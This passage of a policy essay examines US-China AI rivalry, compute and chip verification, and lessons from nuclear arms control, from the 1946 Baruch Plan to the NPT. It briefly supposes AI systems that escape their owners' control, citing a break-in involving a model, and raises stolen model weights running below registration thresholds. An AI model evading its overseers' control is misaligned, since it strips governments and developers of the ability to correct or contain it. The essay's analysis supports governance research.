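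Some Chinese laboratories have goals much like those of their American rivals. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Even if that is true, a company that automated its own research might reach superintelligence while aiming only for AGI.

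Chinese official thinking about the dangers may also be changing. In September, VandeHei wrote that Beijing was not troubled by the idea of rogue AI destroying humanity. But in November, *Qiushi* (2026), the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and might threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called an earlier version of the warning the strongest language on the subject from such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal did not call for a slowdown. Its warning could make Chinese leaders more willing to accept limits, but it also suggests that some people close to power now take the possibility of superintelligence seriously.

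The American government has not pursued superintelligence single-mindedly either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction, and David Sacks, then the administration's AI chief, defined winning as getting the world to use American technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that Washington repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports to China, which is odd for a government racing to superintelligence. The stricter rule of November 2026 fits the idea of a race better.

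The public evidence shows Chinese companies competing near the frontier, with a government that wants them to succeed, but it does not show a state crash programme to build superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the race to AGI is taking place among American companies. That was a fair description in 2025, but it now understates what the Chinese laboratories are attempting. A paper from the Hoover Institution (2026), an American think tank, goes to the other extreme and describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The evidence for the race among companies is much stronger.

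### How talk of a race can create one

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 chapter *The most dangerous fiction* concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Some of these actors believe the story, and others may be exaggerating the threat.

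Transformer's article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces how companies have used the race story. In 2017, Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that arms-race language has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home, and quotes senators from both parties on the need to beat China.

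A claim can be true even if a company profits from it, so these motives do not show whether China is racing. Companies have also used the race story to argue for opposing policies. Anthropic has cited competition with China as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

The effect on China is harder to document. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, just after the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one anecdote, but the effect is plausible, because an official who proposes restraint has to explain why the other side would not exploit it.

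In the high-risk game from the treaty section, words alone could change the outcome. A state in that game should hold back if it sees more than a 30 percent chance that its rival will do the same. If Chinese leaders think the chance is 50 percent, holding back gives them an expected −5.6 and racing gives −7.6, so they hold back. If a year of American speeches about winning lowers their estimate to 20 percent, holding back gives −12.6 and racing gives −11.6, so they race, although neither the technology nor the danger has changed. In the low-risk game, both states race whatever they expect of each other, so gentler language would make no difference. People who blame rhetoric for the race are therefore assuming that leaders see the danger as fairly high.

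A race can also become real even if only one side believes in it at first. American and British scientists pressed for an atomic bomb because they feared a German one. Germany never came close to building one, but the Manhattan Project went ahead, and the Soviet Union then built its own bomb. An American build-up against an imagined Chinese race could provoke a real one in the same way, so a description of China that was wrong in 2017 could be fair ten years later. By then, correcting the language would not be enough, because Beijing would also look at what Washington was building and which exports it was blocking.

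### Functional equivalence

The University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy has published a collection of essays against the arms-race framing, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). A related article, *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026), describes a form of cooperation that would not require the superpowers to agree on common rules. It reports on a study of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The bodies disagree about methods but have converged on many goals, such as protecting data and holding people accountable for algorithmic decisions.

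Turobov calls the resulting approach functional equivalence, in which states accept each other's differing rules if those rules give people equivalent protection. The article uses transparency as an example. Asia-Pacific economies emphasise that human officials keep final authority over a decision, ASEAN requires that citizens know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turobov argues that all of these let people examine and contest a decision.

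The same idea could apply to testing models before release. Suppose two countries have these rules:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Private evaluators from an approved list | A government laboratory |
| What the tester receives | Remote access | A full copy of the model |
| When the developer may release it | After 30 days, unless the regulator objects | When the government grants a licence |

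Identical rules would require changing at least one of these systems. Under functional equivalence, the two governments would first agree on what testing must achieve. They might decide that nobody should release a model able to break into a well-defended company network unless its safeguards reliably prevent such attacks.

They could then give both systems the same 20 trial models, ten of which are known to have the dangerous ability. If A's testers stop nine of the ten, B's stop eight, and both let the harmless models through, each country could reasonably accept the other's approvals. If B's testers stop only four because most of their questions are about political content, the two systems do not provide equivalent protection, even if B's written licence requirements are strict.

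This arrangement would avoid one Chinese objection to a treaty, since neither country would have to show its model weights to foreigners. *Qiushi*'s companion article on building a governance system contains similar ideas. It opposes imposing a single regulatory template and calls for national rules that work together. It suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Turobov also recommends beginning with shared problems, including climate, health and education.

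However, countries with equivalent rules may not apply them equally. The trial would show that B's laboratory can recognise a dangerous model, but not that it would block one made by B's most important company. Country A could run its own tests on the model after release, especially easily if B's company had published the weights, but by then nobody could recall it. Users can also strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so equal protection would require that the model lack the dangerous ability itself.

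Pre-release testing also does not stop a developer from training a model and using it privately. Two countries could accept each other's tests for every product on the market while their laboratories used far stronger unreleased models to design the next generation of models.

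## Chips and models compared with uranium and warheads

The nuclear comparison consists of several separate claims, though both the people who use it and the people who reject it often treat it as one. Chips might resemble uranium even if models are nothing like warheads. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it helps to know which nuclear policies wouldn't work for AI.

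### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A nuclear weapon needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this means plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise that share, and uranium is considered highly enriched at 20 percent or more.

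IAEA inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which the agency's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount at which a state's ability to make a bomb can't be ruled out. They also try to detect a loss before the material could be made into a weapon, so the deadline depends on how much processing the material still needs. The detection goals below come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary and apply in states where the agency has not yet concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear work.

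| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to 12 months | One year |

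Nuclear material accounting resembles a stock check in a warehouse. The operator divides a plant into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 320 kg. It should then have 80 kg left. If the operator finds only 78 kg, inspectors ask whether measurement error could explain the missing 2 kg. They also use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved material between counts.

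The IAEA's safeguards have large gaps. At a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1 percent. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the error could therefore be 80 kg, or ten "significant quantities" of 8 kg each. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, concluded that a state with a large plant could divert enough plutonium for a bomb in about a month without detection. Cochran also pointed out that the IAEA's one-month goal for detecting a diversion is longer than the 7 to 10 days a well-prepared state would need to shape the metal.

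The IAEA's significant quantities are a compromise. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that they are not the minimum needed for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. So a chip-tracking system could have serious flaws and still be as good as the nuclear one.

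### Chips as a scarce input

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training a model to enriching uranium, since both depend on an input that is hard to make and possible to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a more exact comparison, likening chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium and data centres to enrichment plants. Unlike uranium, which is used up in making a bomb, chips can be reused to train more models, so inspectors would have to monitor them for as long as the chips work.

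In some respects chips are easier to account for than uranium, because they come in whole units that can carry serial numbers. An inspector who counts 9,990 chips where the register lists 10,000 knows that exactly ten are missing, with no measurement error to allow for.

A frontier training run also needs a much larger plant than a bomb does. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to produce 25 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium a year would probably need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor space. One hundred kilowatts would run about 100 H100s, which would take almost 80 years to complete 10^26 operations.

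Missing chips are harder to find, however. They give off no radiation, so they can cross a border without setting off a detector, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. They also leave no evidence of how they have been used. Centrifuge plants release tiny particles of uranium, which inspectors can analyse to learn whether the operator has enriched beyond the declared level. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent, and that an "IAEA for AI" without one would copy the institution but lack the knowledge that makes it work.

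The comparison between chips and nuclear technology is strongest at the manufacturing stage. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies make the essential parts. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to avoid slowing the logic chips down.

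With so few factories, Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could track every new AI chip from the start or, at worst, halt production. Nuclear equipment is less concentrated. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between six and 59 manufacturers. (The group is a set of countries that coordinate their nuclear export controls.)

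China is trying to build its own supply chain. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China had begun to produce deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, an older type than EUV. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese lithography at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and says that a Chinese EUV prototype had not yet made a chip.

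In October the Shanghai company Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source, one component of an EUV machine, and promised a commercial version within three to five years. Experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggested that the announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its export restrictions were pointless.

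For now, then, chips still resemble a scarce nuclear input. But China can weaken the chokepoint without matching ASML, since Meituan has already trained a model entirely on Chinese chips. Export controls also give Chinese firms a strong reason to replace foreign suppliers, so using the chokepoint against a rival may bring it to an end sooner. Denying chips to China can work only while the chokepoint lasts, but a treaty could outlast it if China joined and opened its own factories to inspectors.

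### A minimum that keeps falling

The comparison with uranium fails over time. Physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, and skill changes the amount needed only modestly. For a 20-kiloton weapon, about the size of the Nagasaki bomb, Cochran gives estimates of 6 kg of plutonium for designers with low technical ability and 3 kg for the most capable. The IAEA's 1980 glossary set the significant quantity of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium at 25 kg, and the agency still uses that figure.

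No equivalent figure for chips could last that long. If negotiators decided that a model trained with 10^26 operations was dangerous, and wanted to find any cluster that could complete the training in a year, they would at first be looking for clusters of about 8,000 H100s. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, that number would drop to about 2,600 after one year and 100 after four.

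Negotiators could keep lowering the compute limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest running a broad set of tests on new models and lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. Each reduction would bring more laboratories and companies under the rules, including many that had never posed a threat.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, tracking new chips would be more likely than other controls to remain effective despite this trend, because it follows each chip from the factory and does not depend on the size of a cluster. A factory for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build covertly, but they worry that a hidden factory would become more practical if a dangerous model needed fewer or simpler chips.

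*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that rules on compute may influence when a capability spreads, rather than whether it does. Nuclear safeguards are more ambitious, because they are meant to stop a state from ever turning civilian material into a bomb. A chip agreement might delay a capability's spread by ten years, for example, but governments would have to know how they wanted to use that time.

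### Copying a model

The comparison between models and warheads fails most completely on copying and theft. Every warhead needs its own fissile material, so a thief who steals a bomb's design still has to make or acquire that material. A thief who steals a model's weights has the finished product and does not need to train it.

A trained model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold the whole model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires registration only for clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so a thief could run a stolen frontier model on hardware that nobody had to register.

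Chips would still limit how much the thief could do. Sixteen H100s might serve a small office, but running tens of thousands of AI agents at once would take a large data centre. A stolen model also becomes outdated as newer ones appear. Chip controls can restrict large-scale use of a copied model, though they cannot stop someone from possessing it. They offer some protection if the danger comes from large numbers of automated researchers, but very little if a single copy could help a terrorist design a pathogen.

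### Civil use and private ownership

A warhead has one purpose, while the same AI model can serve a bank, a hospital and an army. This is the main argument for treating AI as a general-purpose technology, and it also affects what inspectors can check. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. The United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries intended to keep civil programmes from doing either. By contrast, an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help someone make a nerve toxin.

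A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and according to Cochran's paper, a reconfigured plant can reach full production within hours. But an inspector with a uranium sample can tell 5 percent enrichment from 90 percent, whereas no single measurement separates a safe AI model from a dangerous one.

Nuclear restraint also requires less sacrifice, because a state can give up its weapons and keep its power stations. Giving up the most capable AI models would mean losing their medical and commercial uses too.

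Companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero report that firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments two. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, contrasts governments' tight control of nuclear weapons with Washington's much weaker control of the AI industry.

Private ownership of chips and models is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. The better comparison is with the civil nuclear industry, where private companies own many of the plants. In the IAEA's system, the operator keeps records, a national authority checks them and reports to the agency, and the agency independently verifies what was reported. Governments could build the same three layers for data centres.

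Nuclear safeguards have a way to protect trade secrets. A state can ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step in a process. Inspectors then measure what goes in and what comes out without watching the step itself. At an AI company, they could count the chips and meter the electricity without seeing any code. But the output would be a file of numbers, and inspectors could not determine what the model can do from the file's size or the electricity used.

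### A weapon that might not obey its owner

A nuclear weapon does nothing until someone uses it, and both deterrence and arms control assume that governments decide when that happens. Much nuclear safety work aims to keep the wrong people from using a weapon. Klyman and Piliero describe how the United States shared permissive action links, which are coded locks on the weapons, with the Soviet Union. An equivalent for AI would have to guard against the model itself as well as intruders, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

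The nuclear comparison therefore fails on this point too, and the difference makes AI harder to control. A state could comply with an agreement in good faith and still cause a disaster, and inspecting its intentions would not prevent it. But the same danger gives rivals a stronger reason to cooperate, because even the winner of a race to superintelligence might lose control of it, while a government that builds a bomb can expect to control it.

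### The value of being first

Nuclear rivals can settle for rough equality because additional warheads soon add little. Suppose 50 warheads are enough to destroy a rival's largest cities. A state with 500 that expects a tenth of them to survive a surprise attack already has enough to retaliate. Its rival would still face retaliation even if it built 5,000, unless the extra weapons let it destroy more of the 500.

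Rough verification is enough between states with large arsenals, since a dozen hidden warheads would change very little. A state with no nuclear weapons needs closer verification, because its first bomb would transform its position. That is why the IAEA searches for missing kilograms of nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

Klyman and Piliero say that one way AI differs from nuclear weapons is that its advantages "don't plateau." Nobody knows whether a lead in AI will compound or will instead fade as the easy discoveries run out.

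The difference can be large even if the follower is never more than a few months behind. Suppose two developers follow the same path, seven months apart, and AI helps the leader double its research speed in the first 12 months. The table shows how many times faster the leader works than the follower, depending on how long later doublings take.

| Later doublings of research speed | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 23 |
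|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes half as long as the one before | 1.58 | 2.17 | 8.00 |
| Each takes 12 months | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Each takes twice as long as the one before | 1.41 | 1.30 | 1.25 |

The growth in the top row could not continue for long, because research speed would become infinite in month 24. Shortages of chips and electricity, and the time that experiments take, would slow it before then. But by month 23 the leader would already be working eight times as fast as its rival.

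The lag is seven months in all three rows, so Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models cannot show which row is closest to the truth. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, and whether that effect is growing, would give better evidence. But a modest speed-up in a single year would be compatible with all three rows.

### How much restraint can rest on parity

If a lead in AI tends to fade, an agreement could work much like one between nuclear powers. A government could tolerate being a few months behind, and minor cheating would bring only a small advantage. Two governments could accept rough equality, modest inspections and perhaps even a purely political commitment, because neither's survival would depend on the other's honesty.

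If a lead in AI compounds, being equal when they sign an agreement gives the parties little protection. One that secretly resumed work could turn a head start of a few months into an overwhelming advantage, and its victim might have no comparable AI to respond with. Inspectors would have to find the violation before the advantage became overwhelming. The IAEA's 2001 glossary applies the same principle to nuclear weapons: detection time should roughly match the time needed to make bomb parts.

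Cochran showed that the agency's one-month goal does not meet that standard for metal. The world can tolerate this shortfall partly because one new bomb would not disarm the existing nuclear powers. A government that expected AI progress to compound could not accept the same delay in detection.

Even then, a country that fell behind in AI could threaten nuclear retaliation against an invasion, as long as its rival's AI could not disable its missiles and submarines. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would add an earlier threat, against the rival's AI project. Nuclear parity might prevent conquest for a time, but it would not stop either side from losing control of its own models.

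Without an agreement, parity can also make matters worse, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Hatz's review cites later modelling that also finds closely matched competitors especially dangerous. Laboratories may rush AI development when they are evenly matched, even though parity between nuclear arsenals can discourage war.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

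Washington and Beijing do not have a binding agreement on AI yet. An American government that expects its lead to compound will be reluctant to give it up, and a Chinese government that expects the same will be reluctant to accept a freeze that leaves it behind. Either might still agree if it feared losing control of AI more than losing the race.

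## What the history of nuclear diplomacy does and does not teach

In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, American and Soviet diplomats argued over whether a control agreement would leave one side permanently behind, and failed to agree. Later talks produced a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. People draw lessons for AI from all three episodes, and some of those lessons contradict each other.

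### International ownership

In January 1946 the US State Department asked a committee for a plan to control atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, led it with David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company. Advisers under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most of the work, and the committee finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) retells the report's history for people thinking about AI.

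The advisers thought inspection alone would fail because the same plant could make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors would have had to guess what its owners intended. The report therefore proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. A state that ran such a plant itself would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. States could still run power stations with fuel from the Authority.

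The Authority would also do its own research, including on weapons, because the report argued that a mere police force was unlikely to know enough to recognise new threats. It would spread its plants across several countries so that, if the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, no state would start far ahead.

Under an AI equivalent of the 1946 plan, an international authority would own the chip factories and the largest data centres, and run its own frontier laboratory. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) considers a similar arrangement, which it calls International Monopoly. This would go further than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which leaves chips privately owned. It would also have a weakness that the 1946 plan did not, because a government could obtain the authority's best model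 by stealing one file.

The 1946 plan relied on two technical assumptions that turned out to be wrong. The first was that reactor fuel could be "denatured" by mixing in material that would make it useless for bombs, but scientists soon objected that this would not work reliably. The second was that usable uranium was rare. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that prospectors had found far more of it by the 1950s, and owning the mines was no longer a realistic means of control. An AI treaty that depended on untested monitoring devices, or on a few companies' control of chipmaking, would run the same risks.

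### The Baruch Plan

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. In June 1946 Baruch told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a line that Williams (2005) quotes in a short history of the plan. Baruch had changed the committee's version in several ways:

- Private companies would keep much of the mining and refining.
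- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no state could use its Security Council veto to prevent it.
- The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until the final stage.

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, saw the problem with this order. The Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch wanted the Soviets to give up both at the start, after which Washington could still abandon the plan.

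Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty's taking effect. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. The United States would have disarmed without any reliable way to check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. In December the commission voted ten to none for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go forward without Soviet consent.

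The two sides spent much of their time on the veto, although it mattered little. If a state had broken the treaty, the others could have acted without the Security Council, even by going to war. The Council in the MIRI draft acts by consensus, which gives China the protection that Gromyko demanded. That removes one likely objection, but it changes little about what either power could do to the other after a breach, because each could still act without the Council.

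### Whether a fairer plan would have worked

Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up the project. In Washington, many officials wanted atomic bombs to defend Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

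The two readings lead to different advice. If the plan failed because it was unfair, better drafting might have saved it, but if Stalin would have refused any plan, drafting hardly mattered. Summerscales reports that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal version, which gives the first reading some support. But they could express interest while continuing their secret bomb project, so the evidence for 1946 favours the second reading, which is Zaidi and Dafoe's. This is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side. They think the outcome might have been different if Stalin had died in 1945, or if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces.

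The United States and China are closer to equality in AI than the superpowers were in 1946. Chinese companies already have strong models, and neither country would have to surrender a monopoly. But a freeze would preserve the American lead, and a register of data centres might expose the size of China's computing capacity and the progress of its chipmakers. Secrecy about these gives China an advantage like the one Henry Wallace saw for the Soviets in 1946, when the United States didn't know the extent of their uranium supplies or the progress of their atomic research. If both countries declared their facilities at the same time, the treaty would at least avoid the Baruch Plan's mistake of requiring the Soviet Union to accept inspection before the United States gave up its bombs.

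American leaders also misjudged the race itself. In September 1944, senior science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Many officials later assumed that the Soviet Union would need much longer, and its first test, in August 1949, surprised them. Officials also knew little about their own arsenal, and a war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 American bombs when there were about seven.

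The same years are a test of the idea that states will attack a rival's project before it is finished. Several American generals wanted to use force to stop the Soviet bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should threaten war. Truman did not attack, even though the Soviet Union could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The public was tired of war, the army had shrunk, and planners did not know where to strike. They also expected the Soviet Union to overrun much of Europe in response. This history should make threats to bomb a nuclear power's data centres less credible. But Zaidi and Dafoe think better intelligence about Soviet progress might have made a strike realistic, and governments today can at least locate large data centres more easily.

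### Three inspections or seven

A few months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the world close to nuclear war, the superpowers were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side would need to inspect some suspicious sites on the other's territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept; neither came from seismology, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

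A hypothetical example shows why science could not settle the matter. Suppose instruments record 20 suspicious events in a year and inspectors choose which sites to visit at random. The table gives their chance of visiting the site of at least one secret test.

| Secret tests among the 20 events | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 35% |
| Five | 60% | 92% |

Three inspections might be enough for a government that thinks a rival needs a series of tests to develop a new weapon, but even seven would be too few for one that fears a single test. Forbidden AI training may be more like the single test, because one successful run produces a finished model that its owner can copy. But unlike an explosion, which is over in an instant, a long training run gives inspectors weeks or months to find it.

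Opponents of the test ban also used real scientific doubt. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical that would be. Opponents assumed that conditions would favour a cheating state, while supporters stressed how hard the digging would be and how much the state would lose if caught. Daley expects a similar contest over compute thresholds, in which people who dislike an agreement treat every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement can't be verified.

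The August 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which outsiders could detect without entering the testing country. It did not ban underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection, and both superpowers continued them. Negotiators did not complete a ban on all nuclear explosions until 1996.

An AI agreement could similarly limit the largest training runs, which are relatively easy to detect, and omit small clusters and the use of existing models. The partial test ban was worth having by itself because it greatly reduced radioactive fallout. A limit on large training runs would be less valuable by itself if developers could reach the same capabilities with small clusters or existing models.

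### The non-proliferation bargain

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a more modest forecast by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who identified eight more countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. Nine countries have them today, although about 40 could build them. Nine is far fewer than Kennedy warned of, but only three fewer than the 12 McNamara thought possible. It is unclear how much credit the NPT deserves, since many countries also relied on American protection.

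The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the core of the treaty between themselves. By the end of 1966 they agreed that nuclear powers should not pass weapons technology to anyone else. Other countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots", and some of them were capable enough for their objections to matter. They secured several changes in 1967 and 1968:

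- Inspections must not hamper a country's economic or technological development.
- All parties have a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology.
- The nuclear powers must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Supporters of an AI treaty cite the NPT as a precedent because almost every country belongs to it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the number of parties as 191.

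By 1968 each superpower had thousands of nuclear weapons and could destroy the other. The NPT required neither to give up a weapon by any date, and it helped both by discouraging new nuclear powers. In 1946 an agreement would have required the United States to surrender its monopoly and the Soviet Union to abandon a bomb project it considered vital. The NPT succeeded partly because it required so much less of the two strongest states.

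The NPT is a good precedent for an agreement in which Washington and Beijing try to keep dangerous AI from everyone else, but a poor one for a treaty that stops their own work. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology without having a ready substitute for it. They suggest a version of the NPT for AI that would also include rules on use and a share of the benefits for other countries, but this would do little about a race between the United States and China.

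### Sharing technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), bases a mathematical model on the NPT's exchange of civilian technology for restraint. A leader and a laggard each have a stock of AI knowledge. In every period, each can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν, but it may cause an accident that hurts both sides. A discovery at the frontier has a probability θ of being transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser.

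Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

In one of the paper's examples, the laggard's research has a 40 percent chance (ν = 0.4) of producing a discovery that the leader already has. That discovery is worth 0.45 per period to the laggard, or about 8.6 over the whole future if each period counts for 95 percent as much as the one before. A 40 percent chance of it is therefore worth 3.4. One side's research also causes accidents that reduce each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period. The laggard loses only 1.25 by doing research, 1 in spending and 0.25 in accidents, so without a deal it will keep going even if it has no hope of winning. Whether a deal is possible depends on how far behind it is.

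| Laggard's distance behind, in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Willing to share | Prefers to race | Race |
| Two | Willing to share | Willing to stop | Deal |
| Three or more | Prefers not to share | Willing to stop | Race |

Stafford and Trager find that a leader and a laggard can make a deal only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, which they call the Goldilocks effect. A laggard that is close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a distant one does not worry the leader enough. In their example, the stakes must also be high. If losing the race reduces a state's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the leader will not share its technology, whatever the gap.

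Paying the laggard to stop can fail where sharing technology with it works. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps it close enough to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. For some parameter values in the model, a deal can survive even if the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is secretly doing research.

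The historian Swango disputes the comparison with the NPT, arguing that the United States was not committed to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it shared technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of civilian technology was still essential to winning those countries' support. Their case is stronger for the years after India's 1974 nuclear test, when most suppliers began to make their help conditional on membership of non-proliferation agreements. Sharing technology also carried a risk, since India and Pakistan both received peaceful nuclear assistance before they built bombs.

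For AI, the main difficulty is that China, as the laggard, would have to leave transformative AI to the United States, which would continue to build it. The deal would remove one competitor and prevent some accidents along the way. But the model assumes that whoever builds transformative AI first benefits, so it does not cover the case where the winner loses control of its own system.

The American government would also need something to offer. Chinese companies already publish many of their best AI models, so older American ones might not be much of an incentive. In the model, relaxing export controls is also a form of sharing, and a government that mainly wants to spread AI through its economy might want more chips. But China could use the same chips to train a forbidden AI model. Washington's restrictions of November 2026 moved away from sharing.

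### Time and warning

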